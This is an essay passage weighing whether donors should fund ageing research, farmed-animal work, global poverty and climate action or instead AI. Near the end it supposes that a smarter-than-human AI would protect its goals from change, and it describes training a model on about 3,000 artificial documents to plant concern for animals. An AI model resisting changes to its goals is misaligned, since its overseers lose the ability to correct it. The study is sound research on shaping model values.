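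Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone is then no worse than killing 19 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, and most people would consider the second plan an atrocity. Bostrom replied that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That explains why the second plan seems worse, but it doesn't make the first reassuring, since the first might leave nobody alive.

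### Could superintelligence cure ageing?

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch leads to very long lives. In *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, Miller (2026) thinks achieving such long lives is much harder than AI's supporters believe. Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, wants people to live longer but opposes the race to build superintelligence.

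His first argument is that AI learned to produce text, music and pictures from billions of examples, but nobody has comparable data on how human bodies change with age. Research papers don't contain it. Collecting it would mean measuring people of many ages, ancestries and medical histories in great detail, which would require their consent and might conflict with privacy laws. He guesses that scientists have about 0.01 per cent of what they would need.

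The second argument is that feedback is slower in ageing research. Developers improve a chatbot by asking people to rate its answers, and each rating takes seconds. Finding out whether a drug slows ageing, and what else it does to the body, could take decades.

One commenter replied that superintelligence could collect its own data. It might run trillions of experiments on small tissue samples and test treatments on short-lived animals such as worms. Some genetically altered zebrafish develop cancer within two to four weeks, so researchers could quickly see whether a treatment worked. The commenter also suggested simulating the body from the atoms up and testing repairs on bodies donated to science. Another commenter expected cures within about a decade even if superintelligence needed slow experiments, and thought China might collect data that the United States would not.

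Miller considered most of this wildly speculative. He wrote that biology has no simple laws from which to simulate a whole body, and that tiny robots that hunted cancer cells would probably kill many of their first patients. A third commenter agreed, and thought people were wrong to assume that an AI that excels at mathematics competitions would soon be able to end death.

The commenters respond well to the claim that the data don't exist, since experiments produce data. Their response on human feedback is weaker, because treatments that work in worms often fail in people. But a trial might not need decades if the effect were large. Roughly 2 per cent of people aged about 70 normally die each year. If a treatment halved that rate, about 25 of 500 treated people would die within five years, compared with about 48 of 500 untreated people, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A five-year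 trial would still miss a harm that took twenty years to appear.

How much Miller's doubts matter depends on what the alternative is. Suppose, in Bostrom's simplest model, that a safe launch has only a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise changes nothing. Launching still raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below 77 per cent, because the possible gain is so large. But this result assumes that people would otherwise never cure ageing, and Miller thinks they could do it directly.

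### Spending AI's budget on ageing research

Miller claims that redirecting the money now going into superintelligence to longevity research would increase the field's funding at least a hundredfold, and would probably solve ageing faster. In an earlier online debate, a critic of AI estimated that the industry spent around $200 billion a year on research, and that less than $10 billion went to longevity. By those figures, the increase would be at least twentyfold. The gap between the two estimates probably depends on how much ordinary medical research is counted as longevity research.

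The reply in that debate was that humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. The writer was very worried about AI and opposed the current rush to build it, but still expected AI to do more for longevity than the same money spent on medical research. The argument has some merit, because a field that suddenly received twenty times as much money would run short of trained scientists and laboratories, and would have to pay for weaker ideas.

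No donor faces this choice, however, because investors put most of that money into AI for profit and wouldn't give it to ageing research if AI companies closed. A donor has to compare two relatively small gifts. On the figures from the debate, $10 million would be at least 0.1 per cent of a year's spending on longevity but only 0.005 per cent of spending on AI, so the gift to AI would need to be at least 20 times as useful relative to the size of its field. That might be true of a gift that funds a neglected dataset, but it is hard to believe of a gift to AI in general.

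### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Trials of drugs that companies found or designed with AI give some evidence about how much AI helps patients. Their results up to the end of 2025 were mixed.

The most encouraging result came from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The improvement is promising because existing drugs mostly slow the decline, but the groups were small and the trial's main purpose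 was to test safety.

Other drugs did worse. BenevolentAI tested an eczema cream on 91 patients and reported in 2023 that it worked no better than a placebo. Recursion used AI to find an existing compound that might treat a disease of blood vessels in the brain, then tested it in a trial with 62 participants. Early scans suggested that the highest dose might help, but longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025.

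Takeda announced in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. The companies that discovered it relied heavily on physics-based computer simulations, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition.

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that, across the field, 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent succeeded in the second stage, which tests whether a drug works. That was close to the usual rate, though few drugs had got that far.

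One explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules the body tolerates, while researchers still don't know enough about diseases to choose the right protein to target. That would support Miller's point about missing data. The results also fit the earlier formula for a partial speed-up. Insilico said it went from choosing a target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, but when the rentosertib results appeared, the company had been testing the drug in people for more than three years and still needed a larger trial.

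None of these drugs treats ageing itself, and companies designed them before today's best AI existed. They show that AI can help find useful drugs, but they give little idea of what much more capable systems could do.

### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's choice

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan, a doctor, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In 2016 it set out to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. It also funded other causes, including education and immigration reform. In November 2025 it announced that Biohub, its network of research institutes, would become its main focus and concentrate on combining AI with biology.

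The initiative had spent about $4 billion on basic science over the previous decade and planned to spend about $1 billion a year on Biohub. It said it would expand its computing power to 10,000 specialised chips by 2028. It brought in the team from EvolutionaryScale, a company that trains AI models on proteins, and put one of the company's founders in charge of Biohub's science.

Biohub is mostly trying to speed up one use of AI. Like the entrants in the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge, it wants to build models that predict how cells react to changes, and it is paying for the data the models need. In early 2025 it started the Billion Cells Project with several companies to measure gene activity in a billion individual cells. If Miller is right that missing data are the main obstacle, the project may be more valuable than the chips.

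The same choice may not be best for smaller donors. An organisation that spends $1 billion a year can collect data, train models and run laboratories all at once, whereas a donor with $1 million might achieve more by paying for measurements that Biohub doesn't make. Zuckerberg also runs a company that is spending heavily on AI, so his confidence in AI is weak evidence that others should share it.

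### Ageing research as a way to slow AI

The direct route might also affect AI. If some people want superintelligence quickly because they expect to die without it, progress on ageing would give them less reason to hurry. *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI* argues that AI developers accept a risk of killing everyone partly because they don't want to die, and that this is a deeper motive than money.

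Bostrom's model supports part of the argument, because people who expect to live longer have more to lose and more time to wait for safer AI. Suppose ageing research raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to wait before launch increases from 9.4 to about 15 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to 10 per cent.

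Treatments could justify delaying superintelligence even before they exist. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people could expect to be alive then. Waiting that long would carry about as much risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. Some of his readers complained that he estimates the effect of such a breakthrough but not its probability, and so makes early superintelligence look more necessary than it may be. Bostrom does write that a breakthrough without advanced AI is more plausible if such AI is several decades away.

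If powerful AI arrives within ten years, ageing research probably won't have changed anyone's expectations by then. Researchers have found drugs that extend the lives of mice, but have yet to show that any drug does the same for healthy people.

The argument also relies on a guess about AI developers' motives. They may be driven more by profit, status, curiosity or rivalry, and a longer life wouldn't remove any of those. One advocate of ageing research admitted that the first step should be to ask developers what they want. The advocate also worried that longer careers might help AI companies more than safety researchers, because the companies employ far more people. Success could increase the pressure to build superintelligence if people saw one treatment work and wanted the rest sooner.

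For a donor who cares about ageing, this argument matters more in choosing between kinds of AI than in justifying ageing research, since the treatments would be worth having anyway. If a narrow model helped to find a drug that gave people ten more healthy years, the drug would save lives, and people would also lose less by waiting for safer superintelligence. Speeding up AI in general might produce the same drug, but it would also leave less time for safety research.

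## Farmed animals, global poverty and climate change

A cure for ageing would have patients waiting for it and few organised opponents. A donor who hopes that AI will end factory farming can't count on similar demand or so little opposition, since many shoppers may go on preferring meat from animals and AI can also help the farms. The argument also fits global poverty and climate change badly, because many remedies for poverty already exist and lack only the money to deliver them, and carbon dioxide builds up in the air while people wait for better technology.

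### Will AI make factory farms obsolete?

Much of the hope rests on cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* lists what would have to go right for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of skilled work, to get this meat to consumers. Somebody has to direct AI at the problem, AI has to solve the remaining science, companies have to build the factories, regulators have to move faster, governments have to lift their bans, and shoppers have to buy the product. For illustration, the post gives the last five steps probabilities of 95, 85, 50, 40 and 70 per cent, which multiply to about 11 per cent.

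These figures aren't forecasts, and the result depends heavily on the estimates for the regulators and the bans. If each of those two steps is given 80 per cent, the product rises to 36 per cent. One commenter objected that the steps can happen more than once, since a country can ban cultivated meat and later lift the ban. The list is more useful for showing where AI would help.

Transformative AI (TAI) would probably help most with the science of clean meat. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) points out that the relevant cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours, so an automated laboratory could run many experiments quickly. Progress has been fast even without such AI. The liquid that feeds the cells costs over 99 per cent less than a decade ago, according to an industry analysis summarised in Frozen Food Europe's *Alternative Protein Sector Shows Signs of Recovery Despite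 Uneven Consumer Demand*.

Building enough factories is a harder problem. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* cites an estimate that making just 0.3 per cent of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry. If AI made each bioreactor ten times as productive, that share would still take about one to four times the industry's capacity. Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* lists the obstacles and expresses doubt that AI will do much to reduce infrastructure costs.

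Investors seem to have reached a similar view. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* reports that funding for companies making alternatives to animal protein fell from more than $5 billion in 2021 to $881 million last year, of which only $74 million went to cultivated meat and seafood. Two of the best-known companies, one of which had built the world's largest cultivated meat factory, closed within days of each other in late 2025.

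The law may also stand in the way. Food Engineering's *Cultured Meat Faces Old and New Obstacles* lists seven American states, including Florida and Montana, that ban or suspend the sale of cultivated meat. Italy and Hungary also ban it. Farm lobbies drive most of this opposition, and they might fight harder against a product that threatened to succeed. But a ban becomes more expensive to keep if neighbouring states are gaining jobs and tax revenue from the new industry.

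### Cheaper substitutes and cheaper animals

Even if AI overcomes all these obstacles, cultivated meat will still have to compete with meat from animals. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that the robots, cheap equipment and biological knowledge that would make cultivated meat affordable would also make animal farming cheaper, by cutting the cost of barns and improving livestock breeding. The main cost of both would then be feed such as corn and soy.

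Cultivated meat has one inherent advantage, because animals use some of their feed to grow bones and move around. This advantage is much larger for beef than for shrimp, which need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram of growth and so waste little. A technology that replaced beef but not shrimp would spare relatively few animals, which matters to a donor who measures impact by the number of animals spared.

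Price may not decide which meat people eat. If people become very rich, conventional and cultivated meat might both cost them a negligible share of their income, and they would eat whichever they liked better. According to the post, only 13 per cent of consumers would choose cultivated meat today. The post's guess is an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI leads to workable cultivated meat and a 40 per cent chance that it then supplies most of the world's meat, or 32 per cent overall. An earlier estimate put the second figure at 70 per cent, which would raise the overall chance to 56 per cent. Both estimates rest on little evidence, because hardly anyone has been able to buy cultivated meat. People who taste it and can't tell the difference may care less about its origin than they now expect.

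AI is also changing farms directly. In precision livestock farming, cameras and sensors monitor the animals, and software detects possible signs of illness or distress. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* notes that this could let campaigners check whether a company is keeping its welfare promises. It could also let companies argue that they no longer need to remove cages. Even when the technology does improve welfare, it may make the farm more profitable. Some advocates have hoped that a long series of welfare demands would make factory farming unprofitable. Software that raises both welfare and profits undermines that plan, although the animals would still benefit.

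The case for speeding up AI in general is therefore weak here, and speeding up one specific use of it looks better. Cultivated meat companies guard their data on cell lines and growth media, much as drug companies do, so open data could help the whole field without helping poultry farms much. Some funders have started to pay for such data. The research organisation New Harvest, for example, will use the Bezos Earth Fund's *Cell Meat AI* grant to set up a shared collection of data and tests.

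Plant-based food offers quicker results. The Food Intelligence Lab, which began with $2 million from the same fund, is training models to predict how food will taste and feel in the mouth. In Food Ingredients First's *Open-source AI lab aims to close taste and texture gaps*, the lab's director of machine learning says that combining human expertise with an algorithm raised a trained panel's satisfaction with two kinds of plant-based dairy product by 29 and 26 per cent in a week. This is the lab's own account of an early test, and a trained panel's ratings may not match shoppers'. But a new recipe needs no new bioreactors, so more of the gain could reach shoppers.

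### The claim that factory farming can't survive

One critic within the animal movement argues that all this is irrelevant because only two futures are plausible: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence changes the world so completely that today's farms, laws and lobbies disappear. On this view, AI that can do everything a person can could not plausibly coexist with a state legislature that still protects cattle ranchers. Many people who work on AI safety also expect biological humans to become rare or unimportant, in which case few people would be left to eat meat.

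The critic is right that forecasts often change one thing and assume everything else stays the same. The 11 per cent calculation does this, as its author acknowledges. But institutions will not necessarily change in the animals' favour. American ports still pay some dock workers whose jobs machines have taken over, because a contract requires it. A future government could protect farming for reasons that have just as little to do with efficiency. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* recounts a similar warning from Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farm animals at the funder Coefficient Giving. He told Patel that people might use better technology to farm more intensively, and that culture and politics could block even an excellent substitute.

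A donor doesn't have to settle this dispute to assess a gift that would speed up cultivated meat. If AI will end factory farming whatever anyone does, the gift achieves little beyond ending it sooner. If AI leaves politics and tastes largely unchanged, the gift faces the obstacles described above. The gift matters most if AI makes substitutes feasible but people still decide whether to use them.

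### What animal advocates might do

In a memo for Anima International, the two researchers who proposed the obsolescence discount concluded that AI wasn't yet a reason for radical changes in animal advocacy. They recommended raising money from people who have invested in AI and using AI for ordinary campaigns that produce results soon, for instance to check whether companies are keeping their commitments. They advised against campaigns to regulate precision livestock farming, because these would take years to succeed and the world might have changed by then.

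For research, they mainly suggested watching for decisions that could last. The United States government buys surplus farm products, which keeps some farming profitable even when nobody wants the meat. If a future law did the same and AI enforced it, animals might remain on farms long after people had stopped eating them. An international agreement to protect "historical practices" could have a similar effect. The researchers knew of no concrete project to fund. They also expected machines to eventually replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen, leaving mostly wild animals that people kept for sentimental reasons.

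*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* suggests some tasks that donors could begin now. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, an authority on Islamic law, approved cultivated meat under certain conditions, but current production methods don't meet them. Helping companies meet these conditions could matter to as many as 2 billion people. Another task is preventing further bans on cultivated meat. Better AI wouldn't make either task easier, and both would raise pass-through.

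The same post recommends that the movement mostly invest its money and people for later. It gives a chance of more than 20 per cent that AI will provide a workable plan for competitive cultivated meat within 15 years or so, and its guess is that each dollar might then do two to five times as much good. At the top of that range, a 20 per cent chance of a fivefold improvement makes a dollar 1.8 times as useful on average. If the dollar also earns 5 per cent a year for ten years, the total gain is a factor of 2.9. An obsolescence discount of 10 per cent a year would reduce that to about 1, so a donor would gain almost nothing by waiting, even on this favourable assumption. Training campaigners seems a better investment than saving money, because campaigners can do useful work in the meantime.

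### Shaping what AI values

Another option is to steer AI by making it care about animals. The memo gives two reasons to doubt that most attempts would work. Changes to today's models may not carry over to much more powerful ones, which developers may train in quite different ways. Values also may not decide the outcome, because a farmer who cares about hens still has to compete with one who doesn't, and AI systems could face similar pressure.

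The researchers' most interesting worry was that an AI that had learned detailed rules about treating farmed hens well might keep hens on farms in order to follow those rules, even if farming would otherwise have died out for economic reasons. They preferred to give AI broad concern for others instead of specific views about hens. They thought well-placed people could usefully work on this, but didn't want it to take money from other promising projects.

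Anima International has since taken a more ambitious position than the memo it funded. Its *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* (June 2026) announced a new team to work on the values of AI models. The group reasons that those values will matter little if AI remains a tool that everyone can adapt, more if a few companies' models advise the people in charge, and enormously if AI makes the decisions itself. It compares today with 1935, when American animal advocates could easily have dismissed the first battery cages as impractical.

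Its fairly modest methods include improving Wikipedia articles that developers use as training data, writing tests that companies will want to do well on, and lobbying for rules. It led a successful campaign to have animal welfare mentioned in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) lists similar approaches among several reasonable options, but warns that clumsy work could alienate AI researchers or make models so preachy that the public turns against the idea.

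One experiment gives the sceptics some support. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small open model on about 3,000 artificial documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of being a good AI assistant. They then asked it 26 questions on topics such as farming, wildlife and research ethics, and another model marked its reasoning. The trained model scored 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. It also became more compassionate towards people, who didn't appear in the documents.

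The comparison was unequal, because the first model was trained on about 5 million words and word fragments of relevant text and the second on fewer than 200,000. For a donor, the more important finding is that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary, unrelated training. Companies use far more training than that, though they could also use far more documents. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Brazilek and Seawell (2026) went on to compare later training in helpfulness with later training in coding, and report that the loss of compassion depends on the subject of the later training.

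An outsider who supplies documents to a company may have no lasting effect unless the company chooses to preserve that effect. Persuading the company to adopt the goal looks more promising, and campaigners have long experience of this kind of persuasion. I would still put only a little effort into this alongside ordinary campaigns, because nobody has shown that a change to one generation of models survives into the next.

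### Global poverty: bednets and chatbots

For poverty, the weakest claim is the first, that a lack of something AI can supply is holding the cause back. An insecticide-treated bednet costs about $5 to deliver and works for about three years. A Cochrane review of trials found that such nets reduce deaths among young children by about 17 per cent where malaria is common. AI could help researchers find better insecticides as mosquitoes grow resistant to the old ones, but the main shortage is still of money to buy and deliver nets.

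A net also loses little value to the obsolescence discount, because its benefits come soon. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, it keeps about 86 per cent of its expected value over three years. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within a decade can therefore still have good reason to buy nets.

AI has more to offer where people lack advice or teaching. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a World Bank randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks, secondary school students attended after-school English sessions where they used a GPT-4 chatbot with guidance from teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students outside the programme, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. On a broader test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31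 standard deviations.

That is a large effect for six weeks. But the students got extra teaching time as well as a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. Students who were already doing well gained most. The programme also needed computers, electricity, an internet connection and teachers willing to stay late, all of which are scarcest in the poorest schools.

The evidence from health care is similar. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But the study found no statistically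 significant difference in how many patients later felt better. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research.

This gap could exist even if the tool works. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so even a useful tool would prevent few bad outcomes, and a study would need a great many patients to detect them. Still, fewer errors on paper are only a step towards better health. The clinics also had to coach staff to act on the software's warnings. A correct malaria diagnosis doesn't help a child if the clinic has run out of the drug, and villages without a clinic can't use the tool.

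Advice can also make matters worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment with 640 small entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom received a chatbot business adviser. On average, it made no difference to their business results. Those who had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, perhaps because they asked about harder problems or couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. A donor who aims to help the poorest would miss this harm by looking only at the average.

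Farming may offer the best opportunity. Farmers in India have to decide when to sow before they know when the monsoon will arrive, and money can't undo a wrong guess once the seedlings have died. In 2025 the Indian government sent forecasts based on AI weather models to about 38 million farmers by text message. In an earlier randomised trial of a monsoon forecast in 250 villages, Burlig and colleagues found that farmers act on such information and plant less when they expect a bad season. A lack of knowledge is holding these farmers back, and once a forecast exists, sending it to them costs almost nothing.

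These examples suggest that donors considering moving money from nets to AI can ask what people on the ground would still lack if they had perfect advice. In much of the work against malaria, they would still lack nets, drugs and staff. Patients in the HIV programmes now face similar shortages. A donor who funds a tutoring tool or a forecast should also expect to pay for the people who make it useful.

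AI could help poor countries a great deal by making the whole world richer, or by producing a cheap one-dose malaria vaccine. But a small donation does little to speed up these changes, and whether they reach the poor depends on the same aid budgets and health systems that are already short of money. A few thousand dollars spent on bed nets now can be expected to save a child's life.

### Climate change: betting on a later solution

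In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an energy conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it wasn't organised to meet them. He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. A few months earlier Bill Gates had made the milder prediction that AI would save more energy than its data centres used. Google has promoted a report in which the Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could help cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. All of them have money in AI, so estimates from elsewhere are useful too.

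The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this use. Generating electricity for all data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The agency projected 300 million tonnes in 2035 in its main scenario, and 500 million if AI grows especially fast.

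However, the agency estimated that existing uses of AI could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. These uses include software that runs factories more efficiently or reduces the energy buildings waste. If only a third of those savings happened and AI grew fast, the savings would roughly cancel out AI's own emissions. The agency saw no momentum towards such wide adoption. It also warned that people might consume more as a result, which would offset some of the savings. For example, they might travel further if self-driving cars made long journeys pleasant.

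Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Green and intelligent*. Nicholas Stern is the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change. His group estimated that AI could reduce emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from data centres. Electricity would account for 1.8 billion tonnes of the reduction, cars for 0.5 to 0.6 billion, and food for 0.9 to 3.0 billion.

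The food estimate depends on people switching to meat and dairy substitutes that AI has helped to improve, which is much the same change in eating habits that animal advocates have struggled to bring about. At the top of the range, food makes up more than half of the total saving. Without it, the saving falls to about 2.3 billion tonnes. That is still more than Stern and colleagues expect data centres to emit, but the margin is much smaller if AI's electricity use is at the high end.

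AI's emissions are also more certain than the savings it could bring. A data centre that runs on gas emits carbon dioxide from the day it opens, whereas the savings arrive only if grid operators, factories and drivers change what they do. Speeding up AI in general therefore adds to emissions without ensuring the savings. A donor who instead pays for software that lets an electricity grid carry more wind and solar power can expect the savings to outweigh the emissions, because the program uses so little electricity that its emissions are small compared with those it could prevent.

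Another weakness of Schmidt's bet is that waiting adds to warming. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the temperature depends roughly on the total that humanity has ever released. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, estimates about 0.45 degrees Celsius of warming for every trillion tonnes. At the present rate of around 40 billion tonnes a year, a decade of emissions adds almost 0.2 degrees.

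If a cure for ageing came late, people would keep dying of ageing until it arrived, and then those deaths would stop. A late solution to climate change would still have to deal with the greenhouse gases emitted in the meantime. Suppose a direct programme could cut emissions by 1 billion tonnes a year starting now, while waiting ten years for AI would allow cuts of 2 billion tonnes a year. The AI programme would take another ten years to match the direct programme's total cuts, and the world would be warmer for all twenty years than if the direct programme had gone ahead. If the AI technology came five years late, catching up would take until year 30.

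AI might also find a cheap way to take carbon dioxide out of the air, which would be the strongest reason to bet on AI. Machines can already do this, but at several hundred dollars a tonne. If AI cut that to $50, removing one year's emissions would still cost $2 trillion, and somebody would have to agree to pay. Removal also can't bring back extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet.

People can start cutting emissions without AI, because solar panels, batteries and heat pumps already exist. Planning permits, grid connections and the price of loans often delay them. Schmidt may be right that the world is badly organised to deal with these delays. But an invention by AI would need permits and connections too, so his reason for giving up on the climate goals is also a reason to doubt the bet on AI. AI that speeds up a permit office or finds spare capacity on a power line could help now,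 and the donor can fund it without assuming that anything better is coming.

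## The claim that every cause now depends on AI

For bednets and emissions cuts, direct work looks worthwhile even to a donor who expects powerful AI soon. Some people think it is a mistake to assess causes one at a time like this, because AI will decide how everything turns out and work on anything else is pointless. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues more mildly that people who believe most moral value lies in the far future should strongly consider working on AI, or on things that will influence it for the better. The author is more than 75 per cent confident of this, and thinks the conclusion depends mainly on how the risk from AI compares with biological risks.

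People who make the strong claim often confuse AI undercutting a project, which makes the project pointless, with work on AI outweighing it, which only means that the work does more good. Suppose campaigners persuade an egg company to stop using cages from 2030. If AI ends egg farming in 2029, it has undercut the campaign. If the hens do leave their cages, but the money spent on the campaign would have done more good in AI safety, work on AI has outweighed the campaign.

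### Three ways AI might undercut everything else

The researchers who proposed the checklist for judging whether AI could solve a problem also found three versions of the strong claim.

Optimists expect good AI to solve the other problems. The researchers reply that even if AI ends factory farming in five years, better conditions for animals until then are worth having. The obstacles on their checklist apply here too, since an AI that obeys the law would still need somebody to change the law. AI may also need people to collect data for some time, because paying someone to inspect chickens for sore feet, for instance, may be cheaper than fitting every barn with sensors.

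They add that if good AI will solve everything, it will also solve the remaining problems with AI, so work on AI would be pointless too. This is only partly right, because someone has to make the AI good before it can solve anything.

Pessimists expect bad AI to kill everyone, which would leave no one for other work to benefit. The researchers compare this with nuclear war, which could also make most other work irrelevant, though few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to spend more on reducing AI risk than nuclear risk. But a 10 per cent chance of disaster removes only about a tenth of the expected value of other work, and less if some of the benefits come before the disaster. The argument justifies dismissing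 all other work only for someone who thinks disaster is very likely.

A third group expects AI to change the world so much that today's plans will stop making sense, and recommends saving money until conditions settle. The researchers answer that some facts probably won't change, such as whether chickens can suffer, and that a field that stops working loses its experts. They also suggest that if AI is as likely to help a project as to hinder it, the two possibilities cancel out and the current plan is still the best option.

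That last point is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty can cancel out in the estimate for each option and still be a reason to wait. Suppose a donor can fund one of two campaigns, and AI will make one of them worth 10 and the other worth nothing, with even odds as to which. Choosing now gives an expected value of 5, while waiting to see which one keeps its value gives 10. The case against waiting is that the campaigns could do good in the meantime.

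### The reasoning they share

The researchers think all three versions depend on the same steps:

1. The value of the future passes through AI, and other causes have no significant effect of their own.
2. So the only effective thing to do is to make AI go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, makes AI go well.

They doubt the first step because it assumes that powerful AI will arrive as a single event ending in either utopia or extinction. They expect many changes, spread over years and differing between places. People have overestimated nuclear weapons in a similar way. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with humanity extinct, civilisation in ruins, or one government holding all the major weapons. None of these happened, and older tools such as diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter. One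 failed forecast is weak evidence about AI, which, unlike a bomb, might eventually act for itself, but it is a reason to leave some room for other causes.

The second step relies on the first, and it also ignores the good that people can do before AI transforms anything.

Even someone who accepts that AI will dominate the future can reject the third step. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding points out that such a future might contain one all-powerful system, or many systems sharing power as companies and voters do now. It might also take decades or centuries to arrive. A donor who hopes to influence a single dominant system may have to guess which one it will be. Vinding thinks social values and institutions could influence many systems at once, so he considers work on them among the most promising options.

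Even if other work is useless, it doesn't follow that work on AI is useful. If AI's effects are hard to predict, the effects of a grant meant to change them are hard to predict too. Suppose a grant would make one kind of AI future slightly more likely than another, but the donor is only 55 per cent sure that this future is the better one. If a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good, the grant's expected value is a tenth of what it would be if the donor were certain.

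### What if AI work simply matters more?

One reader accepted most of the analysis but thought it missed the main argument for working on AI. In this reader's view, AI matters so much that work on it outweighs almost everything else, so it doesn't matter whether AI also undercuts other work. Clatterbuck, one of the researchers, agreed that this would follow if AI work always outweighed other work, but she doubted that it always does. She added that donors should also consider where other people's money is going and what they themselves are especially well placed to do.

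The researchers gave two kinds of exception. AI may do little for some very large problems, perhaps including parts of climate change and factory farming. AI can also make an existing project more valuable. Suppose 100 people want to make a biological weapon and only one knows how. Controls on the ingredients can prevent at most one attack. If AI teaches 50 of them, the same controls might prevent 50 attacks. The reader thought such cases were rare. Nobody in the exchange counted the cases on either side.

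Another reader proposed a more moderate claim, that AI removes perhaps 50 to 90 per cent of the expected value of other causes. That could still justify moving a great deal of money. If campaigns against factory farming keep 30 per cent of their value, a donor who used to think them twice as good as AI work should now switch, since 2 × 0.3 is less than 1, but a donor who thought them five times as good should not. To remain better than AI work, a campaign would need to have been more than twice as good if AI removes 50 per cent of its value, and more than 10 times as good if AI removes 90 per cent.

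The researchers accepted that the chance of AI solving a problem can greatly reduce a project's value. But they didn't want to replace one general rule with a milder one, because AI can also make problems worse or raise the stakes of decisions people make now. This seems right for anyone who can study individual projects. A donor without time for that could still apply the obsolescence discount.

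A third reader pointed out a danger in defending other causes project by project. People may ask whether AI makes their current work useless, find that it doesn't, and carry on, when they could be doing something much better. It would be surprising if expecting powerful AI soon left the list of most important causes almost unchanged. Another suggestion was to spend less on slow projects in poverty, animal welfare and climate change, more on AI, and the same as before on nuclear and pandemic risks, which AI may increase. The researchers thought this could be sensible, and noted that if funders put AI in the same budget as those other catastrophic risks without enlarging it, the risks compete for money.

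### The argument from suffering

Some people care mainly about preventing suffering, including that of animals and perhaps of future machines. For them, a future full of misery might be worse than extinction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Lukas Gloor, argues that they should focus on AI for the same reason as people who hope for utopia. AI smarter than humans would plausibly be better than humans at protecting its goals from change, so whoever influences those goals at the start may influence the world for a very long time, whatever cause they care about.

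Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* examines this case without fully accepting it. It grants that AI could help harmful values dominate permanently, expand systems like factory farming, or lead to artificial minds that suffer. But it asks whether today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and whether AI might spread as slowly as electricity did. It also questions whether a few altruists can redirect an industry under strong commercial pressure, and whether anyone knows which changes would reduce suffering. Even technical success could backfire, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful to someone who gives it cruel instructions.

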